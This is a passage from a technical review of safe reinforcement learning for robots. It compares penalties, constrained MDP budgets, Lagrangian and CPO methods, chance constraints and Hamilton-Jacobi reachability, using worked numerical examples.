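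Ramirez and colleagues' other objections apply even if a suitable weight exists. They needed seven complete training runs to find an acceptable weight for training a network that used half of its connections. In a classification task with a 70 per cent target, they tried 20 weights across six orders of magnitude and none came within a percentage point of the target, though they concede that a finer search might have found one. They also object that the intended level cannot be read from the weight. An engineer who lowers the weight has relaxed the safety requirement, but the change can look like routine tuning. They accept that penalties are suitable for preferences that are not requirements, and that training with explicit constraints can oscillate or fail to converge.

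Their criticism does not extend to penalties that apply only to the amount by which a policy exceeds a limit. In *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022) multiply the excess of a policy's expected cost over its budget by a factor κ, and apply no penalty while the policy is within budget. In the tie example, any κ above 1 makes taking the risk one time in ten the only best choice. Below that frequency the agent gains by taking more risk, and above it the penalty outweighs the gain.

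Zhang and colleagues prove that a finite κ is enough and give a lower bound for it, but their proof relies on a property that non-convex problems can lack. In the example with the angle, a finite κ still works, but it must exceed 1.73 to move the minimum to 30°, whereas their bound is about 0.58. The method is also less simple than an ordinary penalty, because its penalty depends on the expected cost of the whole policy. An engineer therefore cannot write it into the reward for a single step, and the algorithm has to estimate that cost separately.

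### Policies that stay partly random

Many current algorithms reward the agent for varying its actions. SAC, which Wan and colleagues used on the simulated humanoid, adds a bonus for *entropy*, a measure of how random the choice of action is. A setting called the temperature determines the size of the bonus. With this bonus, the optimal policy gives every action some probability, including fatal ones, so no finite penalty can make it perfectly safe.

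*Viability of Future Actions* extends the penalty theorem to this case. For deterministic dynamics with finitely many states and actions, a large enough penalty keeps the probability of each fatal action below any chosen level δ. The proof's bound on the penalty grows in proportion to the temperature but only with the logarithm of 1/δ, so a much smaller δ requires a relatively small increase in the penalty. A small δ matters because small risks compound over a run. For the car at γ = 0.99 and a temperature of 1, lowering δ from 0.001 to 0.00001 adds only about 13 points to the bound.

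If the penalty is above a certain finite value, the most likely action in every state of the kernel is safe. An engineer can therefore train the random policy and then deploy one that always takes its most likely action. During training, however, the random policy still has a small chance of taking a fatal action at every step.

In a small grid world with a cliff, agents trained with more randomness (a higher temperature) kept further from the edge, because states near the edge offer fewer safe actions and so less entropy. But a higher temperature needs a higher penalty for failure. On the same grid, any fixed penalty became too small once the temperature was high enough.

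The researchers then trained a simulated pendulum without noise, rewarding it for leaning further than its motor could hold and penalising it for falling past 90°. In testing, it took the most likely action at each step, with noise of up to half the maximum torque added. The pendulum stayed up in 16 per cent of runs after training at a temperature of 0.1, and in all runs after training at 0.5. A one-legged hopping robot was less reliable. Even without noise, it avoided failure in only 93 per cent of runs at a temperature of 0.1 and 89 per cent at 1.0, and at high temperatures some of the trained robots stood still.

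### What large penalties do to learning

An engineer who does not know the threshold could in theory choose a very large penalty, but Massiani and colleagues acknowledge that this can lead to poor exploration and numerical problems. Their theorem also assumes an exact value for every state. A neural network estimates the values of many states with the same parameters, so a very large penalty for states outside the kernel can distort its estimates for states inside it. It is an open question whether any finite penalty guarantees safety for such a network.

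*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) measured the effect of fixed penalty weights on six simulated robots. Average motor torque had to stay below 25 per cent, so the penalties were for ongoing torque use rather than failures. A two-legged walker met the limit with no penalty and scored 3,364 points. With a penalty weight of 100, its score fell to 266. With the same penalty weight, a humanoid lost four fifths of its score and still exceeded the limit, at 30.5 per cent. A weight that suited one robot did not necessarily suit another. With a weight of 0.1, a four-legged robot met the limit and kept about three quarters of its score, while a cheetah met it but scored slightly below zero.

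Teaching the task first can limit the damage. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes experiments on agents with penalties of 1 and 1,000 points per violation. For a drone with four rotors, the researchers started the penalised training from a policy that could already follow the route, to avoid poor early exploration.

Researchers disagree about how much tuning penalties need. Zhang and colleagues show that the error in their algorithm's estimates can grow in proportion to the penalty factor κ, because the algorithm evaluates a new policy using states that the old one visited. But they report stable results over a wide range of κ once they put rewards and costs on a common scale. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, cite that method among others and maintain that penalty factors still need careful tuning, and that a poor choice makes the agent either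 act too cautiously or persistently violate its limits.

A well-chosen penalty does not protect the robot while it is learning, either. Massiani and colleagues' theorem describes the optimal policy, and they do not address safe learning. Without a model or earlier data, the robot learns about the penalty for falling only by falling, and it may have to fall many times before its estimates reflect that penalty.

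## Constraining the cost or the probability of failure

With a fixed penalty, the engineer has to guess how many points will produce an acceptable level of risk. The alternative is to state the acceptable level and let the algorithm find the penalty. Researchers usually do this with a *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP, which gives every step a cost as well as a reward and sets a budget d for the cost. The best policy is the one that

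maximises E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

subject to E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d

Here E is the average over all the runs the policy can produce, from all possible starting states. The engineer can add more budgets, each with its own cost. If there are finitely many states and the transition probabilities are known, linear programming finds the best policy exactly, as Achiam, Held and colleagues noted in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017). A robot whose policy is a neural network and which has no model of its surroundings needs an approximate method.

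### The case for a budget

Budgets suit costs that add up, such as energy and motor wear. A unit of charge drains the battery equally whenever the robot uses it, so it makes sense to let the robot spend extra energy to climb a ramp quickly and save energy later.

A budget is also set in the units of the quantity it limits. If the engineer raises the speed bonus in the reward, a fixed penalty has to rise with it, but a budget based on the battery's charge stays the same. Achiam and colleagues tested fixed penalties on a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower area. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot's costs were extremely high, while with a weight of 5, it kept them down but never learned to earn any reward. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found that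 a well-chosen penalty worked about as well as their constrained method when a simulated humanoid learned to squat. However, the right weight varied greatly between tasks, and they saw no clear way to choose it in advance.

Discounting can undo this advantage. Suppose the hospital robot is allowed to use 3,000 units of energy on a trip of 30,000 steps, or an average of 0.1 per step. At γ = 0.99, the matching discounted budget is 10 units. A robot that uses slightly less than 0.1 units per step for the first 1,000 steps and a full unit per step after that stays within the discounted budget, even though it uses about 29,100 units over the whole trip. The remedy is to give the cost its own discount factor, or to leave it undiscounted if the run has a known length.

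### A penalty that adjusts itself

The most common way to solve a constrained problem is to turn the limit into a penalty whose size changes during training. The algorithm maximises

(expected return) − λ · (expected cost − d)

where λ, the *Lagrange multiplier*, is never negative. It works as a price per unit of cost. Training alternates between two updates:

1. The algorithm improves the policy for the current λ, as it would with an ordinary penalty.
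2. It measures the policy's expected cost and replaces λ with λ + α(expected cost − d), or with zero if the result is negative. The number α sets the speed of adjustment.

The price therefore rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under.

For example, suppose a robot can take a shortcut once per run, which earns one extra point and has a cost of 1. The budget is 0.1, so the robot should take the shortcut in one run out of ten. If λ is below 1, the best response is always to take it, and λ then rises by 0.9α. If λ is above 1, the best response is never to take it, and λ falls by 0.1α. Each round of always taking the shortcut is therefore followed by about nine rounds of never taking it. Averaged over training, the robot takes the shortcut as often as the budget allows, but an engineer who stops training at an arbitrary moment gets a policy that either always takes it or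 never does.

Real algorithms change the policy gradually, so its behaviour oscillates instead of switching abruptly. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) develops variants in which the policy itself converges. That policy will still often be randomised. Misra and colleagues point out that finding the best non-random policy in constrained problems is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known.

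The multiplier also lags behind the robot's abilities. In one of Achiam and colleagues' tests, the four-legged robot stayed roughly within its limit until about the 350th round of training. Then it learned to run, and its costs rose sharply before the multiplier could adjust. Starting with a very high multiplier of 1,000 kept a simpler robot within its limit, but could greatly reduce its reward. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) describes a general weakness of the Lagrangian method, which is safe once it has converged but doesn't guarantee the safety of the policies it tries during training.

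### Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam and colleagues designed Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) to keep every policy close to its budget during training. Each update has five steps:

1. The robot runs its current policy and records what happens.
2. From these records, the algorithm estimates how small changes to the policy's parameters would alter the return and the expected cost. It treats both effects as linear.
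3. It finds the change that raises the return most while keeping the predicted cost within budget and the new policy close to the old one. "Close" means that the average difference between their action probabilities, measured by a quantity called KL divergence, is at most β.
4. It checks the proposed change against the recorded data and shrinks it if the estimated cost is over budget.
5. If no change of the permitted size would bring the policy within budget, the algorithm ignores the reward and takes a step that only lowers the cost.

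The new policy has to stay close to the old one because the records cover only states the old policy visited. CPO also computes its multiplier afresh at every update, so the multiplier does not lag behind changes in the policy.

Even if the algorithm solves the third step exactly, the new policy's expected cost can be as high as

d + √(2β) · γε / (1−γ)²

where ε is the largest amount, over all states, by which the new policy's choice of action changes the expected future cost. With β = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the second term is 1,400ε. If each violation costs 1, the discounted total can never exceed 100, so for a budget of 25 the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.054. At γ = 0.999 the factor is about 141,000.

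Achiam and colleagues also derived a stricter update that would never exceed the budget, but its steps are too small to be practical when γ is close to 1. They added a safety margin instead. Besides the cost of being in an unsafe state, the robot incurs a cost equal to the estimated probability of soon entering one. In their simulations, this offset almost all of the approximation error. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) still builds on the CPO update.

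### What an average permits

Solving the constrained problem perfectly can still give a poor safety guarantee. Suppose a run lasts 1,000 steps, each step on which the robot drives too fast near people has a cost of 1, and the budget is an average undiscounted cost of 25 per run. The robot meets this budget if it breaks the limit 25 times in every run, but also if it never breaks the limit in nine runs out of ten and breaks it 250 times in the tenth, a total of five seconds of speeding.

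The average is also taken over starting states. Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021) object in *Feasible Actor-Critic* that a policy can therefore be unsafe from a particular state as long as the overall average is low enough. If one trip in a hundred starts beside a stairwell and always ends in a fall, and the other trips are safe, the robot's failure rate is only 1 per cent. The engineer could not tell from that figure which trips are dangerous.

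A budget of zero is an exception. Since the costs are never negative, their average total can be zero only if the probability of any violation is zero. The trouble with using a CMDP for safety limits therefore comes from budgets above zero.

### Limits on the step, the peak and the run

Researchers have proposed several tighter constraints, some of which still average over runs. The table applies four constraints to the two robots above, assuming violations are spread evenly over the steps.

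| Quantity that the constraint limits | 25 violations in every run | 250 violations in one run out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | 25 | 25 |
| Expected cost at each step | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Expected largest cost in a run | 1 | 0.1 |
| Probability of a run without violations | 0 | 0.9 |

A limit on the expected cost at each step stops a robot from making up for a dangerous moment with a safe one later in the run. However, the limit still applies to an average over runs, so it treats these two robots alike. Even a limit of 0.01 protects weakly, because with an independent 1 per cent risk at each step, almost every run of 1,000 steps includes a violation.

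Per-step safety in the strict sense, as the survey by Zhao and colleagues defines it, involves no averaging, so neither robot passes.

Another option is to limit the largest cost in each run. This is awkward for standard algorithms, which work with sums. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) turns the maximum into a sum by including the highest cost so far in the state and counting, at each step, only the amount by which the new cost exceeds it. If the costs are 2, 5, 3 and 7, the increases are 2, 3, 0 and 2, which add up to 7, the largest cost. An update similar to CPO's can then limit the expected sum.

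A limit on the largest cost in a run also applies to an average over runs. Suppose the robot's top speed near people should be 0.5 m/s. A robot that reaches 0.4 m/s in nine trips out of ten and 1.4 m/s in the tenth has an average top speed of 0.5 m/s, so it meets the limit. The limit is more useful if the cost is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. The largest cost is then 1 if the run had a violation and 0 if it didn't, so its average over runs is the probability of at least one violation.

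Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, address rare but severe violations by limiting the mean of the largest cost plus k times its variance. They prove that the largest cost then stays under the limit with probability at least

1 − 1/(k²ψ + 1)

where ψ is the smallest variance that any policy produces. The robot with one fast trip in ten has a variance of 0.09. If that were also the smallest possible variance, a 99 per cent guarantee would need k to be about 33. The mean plus k times the variance would then be about 3.5 m/s, so the robot would clearly fail the test.

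The formula is conservative because it holds for any distribution of costs. It requires a margin of about ten standard deviations to guarantee a probability of 99 per cent, whereas 2.3 would be enough for a normal distribution. The guarantee is also weak if some policy has almost no variance, because ψ is then close to zero, and so is the guaranteed probability unless k is enormous. The engineer needs to know ψ to turn k into a probability.

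The most direct statement of run-level safety is a *joint chance constraint*, which Wachi and colleagues include among the common formulations:

P(the state is safe at every step of the run) ≥ 1 − δ

With δ = 0.01, at least 99 runs in 100 must have no violations. An unusually careful run cannot make up for a failed one, because each run either passes or fails. But the probability is still an average over runs and starting states, so the robot that always falls beside the stairwell would satisfy the constraint. The constraint also does not limit how badly the remaining 1 per cent of runs can go.

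### From a budget to a probability

A joint chance constraint is hard to learn from directly because each run produces only a 0 or a 1. At a failure rate of 1 per cent, a batch of a hundred runs contains one failure on average. Mestres and colleagues report that using this signal directly tended to stall learning, perhaps because it is sparse. They therefore use a constraint on cumulative cost that implies the chance constraint.

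For a run whose steps are numbered from 0 to T, they set the cost of each step to

- 1 − δ/(T+1) if the state is unsafe
- −δ/(T+1) if it is safe

and require the expected total to be at most zero. Without discounting, this means that the expected number of unsafe steps must be at most δ. The rest of the proof takes one line. The probability that at least one step is unsafe cannot exceed the sum of the probabilities for the individual steps, which is the expected number of unsafe steps. So at most a fraction δ of runs can contain a violation. For a 500-step run and δ = 0.01, a safe step earns a credit of 0.00002, and an unsafe one costs almost a full point.

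With discounting, late violations count for less, and the guarantee weakens. Mestres and colleagues show that the probability of failure can then exceed δ by at most

δT(1−γ) / (2γ^T)

For a fixed run length, this error shrinks in proportion to δT(1−γ) as γ approaches 1. It is small only if the run is short compared with the effective horizon, because in longer runs the γ^T in the denominator makes it grow exponentially. The table uses the paper's exact expression with δ = 0.01. The formula above is a simplified upper bound on that expression.

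| Length of run | γ | Guaranteed limit on the probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 500 steps (10 seconds) | 0.99 | 30% |
| 500 steps | 0.999 | 1.3% |
| 500 steps | 0.9999 | 1.03% |
| 30,000 steps (10 minutes) | 0.9999 | 6.4% |

An engineer who asks for at most a 1 per cent chance of a violation at γ = 0.99 is therefore guaranteed only a chance of at most 30 per cent, even on a ten-second run. Mestres and colleagues give a tighter budget that restores the 1 per cent guarantee, but it limits early violations much more strictly than late ones. For 500 steps at γ = 0.99, it allows a violation on the last step in one run in 100, but on the first step in only about one in 15,000.

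Their experiments use a smoothed cost that also rises as a safe state approaches the edge of the safe set. The smoothed cost is never lower than the original, so the guarantee still holds. They trained policies this way in simulation and then ran them on a humanoid and a drone.

A policy that meets the cumulative constraint also meets the chance constraint (with γ = 1 or the tighter budget), but the reverse need not be true. Suppose 1 per cent of runs contain a violation and each violation lasts fifty steps, or one second. The robot meets a run-level limit of 1 per cent, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.5, fifty times what the cumulative constraint allows. To satisfy that constraint, it could fail in at most one run in 5,000. The two forms agree if every failed run contains exactly one unsafe step, as when runs end at the first violation. Otherwise the cumulative form may rule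 out the policy with the highest reward among those that meet the actual requirement.

### A separate multiplier for every state

A single multiplier gives risk the same weight in every state. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this usually makes a policy too cautious in safe areas and still unsafe in dangerous ones. If the limit has to hold from every starting state, each needs its own multiplier. A robot with continuous position and speed has infinitely many states, so a neural network has to predict the multiplier from the state.

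Ma and colleagues had already built such a network in 2021 and showed that its output can indicate whether the limit can still be met. One of their examples is a car that can brake at 5 m/s², so it needs 10 metres to stop from 10 m/s. At that speed and 50 metres from the wall, the limit does not affect the best policy, so the multiplier should be zero. At the last point where braking still works, it should be positive and finite. At 8 metres, no policy can meet the limit, so the multiplier rises with each update and grows without bound. A large multiplier can therefore mean that the car is unable to stop in time, although the engineer has to choose a threshold for "large".

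Training such a network is difficult, and Ma and colleagues' results oscillated noticeably. The multiplier lags behind the policy, as a single multiplier does, but using a network adds two further problems. Raising the multiplier for a dangerous state may also raise it for safe states nearby. Later, when the policy visits different states, training on them can overwrite a multiplier that the robot still needs.

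The 2026 method, called ALaM, changes both the penalty and the way the network learns. Let F(x) be the expected discounted number of future violations from state x, which should be zero. When F(x) is positive, the policy pays

λ(x)F(x) + (ρ/2)F(x)²

where ρ is a positive number. The network then learns to predict the new multiplier, λ(x) + ρF(x), from examples. The two parts fit together, because the quadratic term already makes the policy respond to each small increase in F(x) at the price λ(x) + ρF(x). If λ(x) is 2, ρ is 10 and F(x) is 0.3, the policy already faces a price of 5 while the network is still learning to replace 2 with 5. This reduces the effect of the delay. If violations remain high, the algorithm also raises ρ, up to a fixed maximum.

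There is a proof that ALaM's multipliers converge and that any policy the method settles on is optimal and safe from every starting state. The proof assumes deterministic dynamics, networks that can represent every function exactly, and a problem that is convex in the policy. Convexity is the most doubtful assumption. Researchers usually obtain it by describing a policy by how often it visits each state and action, but Zhang, Yang and colleagues say this step is hard to extend to infinitely many separate limits. The theorem explains why the method should be stable under ideal conditions, but it does not guarantee that a trained robot is safe.

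### Why the best plan can depend on where it began

A constrained problem may have no single policy that is best from every state. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* gives a two-state example in which the best policy is usually random and depends on how often runs start in each state. The Bellman principle can then fail, as in Moshe Haviv's counterexample, where the best action depends on where planning began.

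*On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) explains the conflict as a budget that the agent has already partly used. Its version uses the same numbers but limits the time spent in bad states. Half of all runs enter the branch with the unavoidable 20 per cent risk, which uses 10 of the 12.5 percentage points allowed. The other half share the remaining 2.5 points, so the limit at the choice is 5 per cent, which only the safer action meets.

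Chong and colleagues prove that the original plan is still optimal when the agent reaches the choice, provided it uses this reduced limit. The Bellman equation also still holds, with each cost weighted by the multiplier from the original problem. If the agent replans with the full 12.5 per cent limit, the new multiplier is zero, so the riskier action carries no penalty.

The adjustment can also go the other way, which is more worrying for safety. In another of Chong and colleagues' examples, a person wants to be broke at most 30 per cent of the time, on average, and has a small chance of winning the lottery. Those who do not win are broke 20 per cent of the time. If the chance of winning is 1 per cent, a winner can squander everything and be broke all the time, and the average is still only 20.8 per cent. For a hospital robot, the rare event might be a child running into the corridor. An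 average limit would barely restrict what the robot did next, because the event is so rare.

Haviv preferred to require that the limit hold in every run. This rules out squandering the lottery win, but in his example no policy meets the requirement, because the agent cannot lower the 20 per cent risk in the unavoidable branch. Chong and colleagues recommend constraining only the consequences of decisions that the agent controls, which leads to the riskier action. Misra and colleagues choose the same action, so both solutions exceed the original limit when all runs from the start are counted.

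If the limit must apply to the whole run, the agent's state can include the remaining budget. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL* (2020) gives an example with a hard budget of 0.5 per run, in which the right action in one state depends on how much is left, so no rule based on the original state alone can make that choice. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) updates the remaining budget during the run and identifies the combinations of state and budget from which the agent can still stay within its limit. For example, a robot at the far end of the corridor might be able to return with three units of charge but not with one.

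Once the state includes the remaining budget, the same situation with a different amount left is a different state, so the Bellman principle applies again. A hard budget also applies to each run separately, so careful runs can't offset reckless ones. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) reviews related methods, including some for chance constraints.

Risk is harder to track than energy. The robot can measure the energy it has used, but a run in which it took a dangerous shortcut without failing looks the same afterwards as one in which it was never in danger. In Haviv's example, the plan has to assign a 20 per cent allowance to one branch and 5 per cent to the other at the start, and the agent must remember its allowance when it reaches the choice. The extra memory also slows learning. Tracking the budget in 100 levels increases the crude robot model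 from 1,000 states to 100,000, and the agent must learn what to do in each one it can reach.

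## Valuing the worst moment in place of the sum

Penalties and budgets apply to totals, so a good moment can usually make up for a bad one. *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability*, a method from control theory, scores a run by its worst moment instead. The engineer first defines a *safety margin* g, which is negative in the failure set and zero or higher everywhere else. For a car, g might be the distance to the nearest wall in metres, with a crash counting as −2. A run with margins of 8, 8, 8 and −2 scores −2, and a run with margins of 1, 1, 1 and 1 scores 1. Adding up the margins would rank the first run higher, with 22 against 4.

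The *safety value* V(s) is the best score any policy can achieve from state s. If it is negative, failure is unavoidable, so the viability kernel consists of the states where V is zero or higher. A car that needs 10 metres to stop has a safety value of 2 when it is 12 metres from the wall, because it can stop two metres short. At 8 metres its safety value is −2, even though its current margin is 8.

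The method's name comes from a partial differential equation that V satisfies in continuous time. Engineers traditionally solve it on a grid of states. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2021) puts the practical limit at about five continuous variables, because the computation grows exponentially with their number. With 100 grid points per variable, five variables need 10¹⁰ points, and a drone described by twelve variables would need 10²⁴. Reinforcement learning is attractive here because it can estimate V from experience, without a grid.

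### An equation with too many solutions

When outcomes are certain, the safety value satisfies

V(s) = min{ g(s), max_a V(s′) }

where s′ is the state that follows action a. The worst margin from now on is either the present one or the worst of the later ones, and the agent can influence only the later ones. If something may disturb the robot, such as wind, the equation also takes the minimum over all possible disturbances.

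Value learning for the discounted return converges from any starting guesses because its update is a *contraction*, meaning that applying it to any two sets of guesses shrinks the largest difference between them by at least a fixed factor.

The update for V is not a contraction, so a wrong initial estimate can persist, as it can for the undiscounted chance of staying safe. If a robot can stand still forever with a margin of 5, the equation becomes V = min{5, V}, which every number up to 5 satisfies. An initial estimate of −3 therefore stays at −3, and the algorithm classifies a safe state as one where failure is unavoidable.

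An exact calculation can avoid this by starting from V = g, which is never too low, and working downwards. Starting there does not protect a learning algorithm, because an error in its data or neural network can push an estimate too low, and the update may not raise it again. *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary bellman operator* (2024) keeps the undiscounted equation and avoids the problem by treating safety as a yes-or-no property. Most researchers have introduced a discount instead.

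### A discount on safety

Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, proposed the version that most later work builds on, the discounted safety Bellman equation:

V(s) = (1 − γ) g(s) + γ min{ g(s), max_a V(s′) }

Here γ again acts as the probability that the run continues. If the run ends, only the present margin counts. Otherwise the original equation applies.

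The update is now a contraction with factor γ, so 5 is the only solution for the robot standing still. At γ = 0.9, a guess of −3 moves to −2.2, then to −1.48, and eventually converges to 5.

An earlier formulation, in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* (Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues), also has a single solution. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) reports that learning can converge faster with the 2019 equation, and that Fisac and colleagues used that equation on a simulated cheetah with 18 state variables, far too many to solve for on a grid.

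### How a doomed car passes as safe

Suppose a car cannot stop in time, and its margins at three successive decisions are 8, 3 and −2, whatever it does. Its true safety value is −2 throughout. With γ = 0.8, the discounted equation gives, working backwards:

1. After the crash: −2.
2. One decision earlier: 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × (−2) = −1.
3. At the start: 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × (−1) = +0.8.

The car is certain to crash, but the method classes it as safe because its starting value is positive. If each step ended the run with probability 0.2, then 20 per cent of runs would end at a margin of 8, 16 per cent at 3, and 64 per cent would crash. Their worst margins average +0.8 because the runs that end early offset the crashes, just as good steps offset bad ones in a sum.

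At γ = 0.9, the last two values become −1.5 and −0.55, so the method correctly classifies the car as doomed. The starting value changes sign at about γ = 0.86.

Even with a high γ, the discounted safety value can be positive before a crash if decisions are frequent. The car that starts braking 8 metres from the wall crashes about 56 decisions later. Its discounted safety value is +0.54 at γ = 0.99 and −1.70 at γ = 0.999.

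The sign of the value also depends on how the engineer scores a crash. At γ = 0.99, a crash would have to score about −3 instead of −2 for this car's value to be negative. The engineer therefore has to choose a penalty again, and a larger one the longer the failure is delayed.

These errors all make a state look safer than it is. The discounted equation mixes in the present margin, which is never lower than the worst margin to come, so it can only raise the safety value. It can therefore class a doomed state as safe, though never the reverse.

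Hsu and colleagues reverse the direction of the error for tasks in which the robot must reach a target without failing on the way. Let l be positive inside the target and negative outside. With positive values standing for success, their equation is

V(s) = (1 − γ) min{ l(s), g(s) } + γ min{ g(s), max{ l(s), max_a V(s′) } }

A run that ends early now counts as a success only if the robot has already arrived. Suppose a robot far from any danger can reach its target in two steps, with target margins of −2, −1 and 1. Its starting value is +0.08 at γ = 0.8 but −0.32 at γ = 0.7, so at γ = 0.7 the method rejects a trip that would succeed. Hsu and colleagues prove that the method never accepts a state from which the robot cannot succeed, and that the wrongful rejections disappear as γ approaches 1. However, the guarantee covers the robot only until it reaches the target. The robot may arrive too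 fast to avoid a later crash, unless the engineer limits the target to states in which it can remain safe.

Raising γ gradually towards 1 during training reduces the distortion but weakens the contraction, which slows learning. Several methods published in 2026 are designed to avoid this trade-off.

### Keeping the sign exact

El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, discount the future without mixing in the present margin. Applied to avoiding failure, and simplified to one step, their equation is

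V(s) = min{ g(s), γ max_a V(s′) }

Multiplying a negative number by γ moves it closer to zero but leaves it negative. The doomed car's values at γ = 0.8 are therefore −2, −1.6 and −1.28. The table compares the starting values under the three equations.

| | Three-decision car, γ = 0.8 | Three-decision car, γ = 0.9 | Car at 8 metres, γ = 0.99 | Car at 8 metres, γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No discount | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
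| Fisac and colleagues | +0.8 | −0.55 | +0.54 | −1.70 |
| El-Hajj and colleagues | −1.28 | −1.62 | −1.14 | −1.89 |

El-Hajj and colleagues prove that their update is a contraction and that its solution is negative in exactly the right states, for any discount. They write out the proofs for reaching a target and note that the same arguments apply to avoiding failure. They assume deterministic dynamics and leave disturbances and randomness to future work.

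Over an endless run, getting the sign exactly right means that the value no longer shows how safe a state is. For the robot standing still, the equation becomes V = min{5, γV}, whose only solution is 0. Every state in the viability kernel has a value of exactly 0, because discounting shrinks even a large margin to nothing if it is far enough in the future.

The discount also makes it hard to learn the difference between a safe state and one where failure is a long way off, even though it no longer distorts the exact answer. At γ = 0.99, a crash 500 steps away has a value of −0.013, so an estimation error of 0.02 could hide it.

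El-Hajj and colleagues tested the method with neural networks on two small systems, using a known model of the dynamics for both. One system had only position and speed as variables, and the other was a car that moves at constant speed and can only steer. The learned values closely matched those computed on a grid, and the boundary of the car's safe set was close to the one computed without discounting.

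*Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) obtains the exact set from a cost that accumulates over time. A sum can do this if safe moments add nothing, since they then cannot offset an unsafe one. A cost budget of zero is strict for the same reason.

### Looking further ahead

In the methods above, each update looks one step ahead and relies on the current estimate for everything after that. News of a crash therefore travels back one step per update. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, use longer stretches of recorded experience. For each state, the algorithm computes a target for the network as follows:

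1. It draws a random look-ahead of n steps, which averages 1/(1−λ). With λ = 0.99, that is 100 steps.
2. It finds the lowest margin that the robot recorded over those n steps.
3. With probability δⁿ, it also takes the current estimate of the safety value at the end of the stretch and keeps the lower of the two numbers. Otherwise it ignores that estimate.

With λ = 0, the method looks one step ahead, and the average target is the same as in Fisac and colleagues' equation, with δ in place of γ. For the doomed car with δ = 0.8, this gives the same wrong value of +0.8. With λ = 0.5, the starting value is −0.35, because a quarter of the look-aheads now reach the crash.

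Chen, Li and colleagues prove that when δ is below 1, the update is a contraction whose factor is the average of δⁿ. For λ = δ = 0.99 this factor is about 0.5, so each exact update at least halves the largest error, whereas a one-step update at γ = 0.99 may reduce it by only 1 per cent. They also prove that the solution approaches the true worst margin as λ approaches 1. Their proof shows that when λ is below 1, the solution still errs towards "safe".

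They want λ to determine accuracy and δ to determine stability, so that an engineer can improve one without harming the other. This separation is complete only in the limit. When they lowered δ from 0.99 to 0.5 on a simulated humanoid walking on flat ground, with λ at its default of 0.99, the share of doomed states that the network classified as safe rose from 0.2 to 17.5 per cent.

The method has two other limits. Real recordings are finite, so the algorithm must cut off the longest look-aheads, and Chen, Li and colleagues have not yet quantified the resulting bias. The method also estimates the safety value of a given policy, not of the best possible one. If that policy brakes too late, the method may predict a crash that a better policy could still prevent.

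### Working back from the end of the run

A run of known length needs no discount. Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, include the step number k in the value and start from the last step K:

V(s, K) = g(s)

V(s, k) = min{ g(s), max_a min_d V(s′, k+1) }

Here d is the disturbance, chosen by an imaginary adversary. The value at the last step is the margin, and each earlier value is computed from the one after it. The calculation ends after K rounds, so it doesn't need a contraction to guarantee convergence. For the doomed car, the value is −2 at every step.

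This objective matches run-level safety better than the endless objectives do, because the engineer specifies how long the run lasts. But like any finite look-ahead, it misses crashes after step K. The engineer must either extend the horizon or require the run to end in a state from which the robot can stay safe.

The equation is exact, but the training method makes two approximations. Neural networks represent the values, with a separate network for each stretch of time. Training works backward from the last stretch, freezing each network and using it as the starting point for the stretch before. Any error in a frozen network can therefore spread to all earlier times, so Feng and colleagues first correct each network against simulated runs.

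The method also considers only extreme settings of each control, such as full braking or full acceleration. In continuous time, the best emergency action is an extreme setting if the controls and disturbances enter the dynamics linearly. In discrete time, an intermediate setting may be better, for example when a drone has to hover between two obstacles. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their method therefore does not converge to the exact optimum in that case.

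### When outcomes are uncertain

Taking the minimum over time still leaves open how to handle chance. Suppose an action has a 0.01 probability of leading to a crash, with a worst margin of −2, and otherwise leads to a worst margin of 5. The average worst margin is 4.93, so the action looks almost as safe as one that never leads to a crash. The safe runs offset the rare crash in the average, as they did under an average cost budget.

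Feng and colleagues avoid this by assuming the worst disturbance within stated bounds. The crash then determines the value, however unlikely it is. Ganai and colleagues warn that this can make a robot too cautious. The robot may never leave its charging station if the bounds allow everyone in the corridor to run straight at it.

The alternative is to score each step 1 if the robot has failed and 0 otherwise, as in the constraint on a run's largest cost. The safety value is then the lowest probability of failure that any policy can achieve, which an engineer can compare with a limit set for the whole run. But a robot that passes a millimetre from a person scores the same as one that keeps two metres away, so the value doesn't reflect near misses.

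### Bringing back the task

If the hospital robot maximises only its safety value, which is its worst margin, it will stay wherever it is furthest from people and do nothing useful. Researchers have therefore combined the safety value with the task in several ways.

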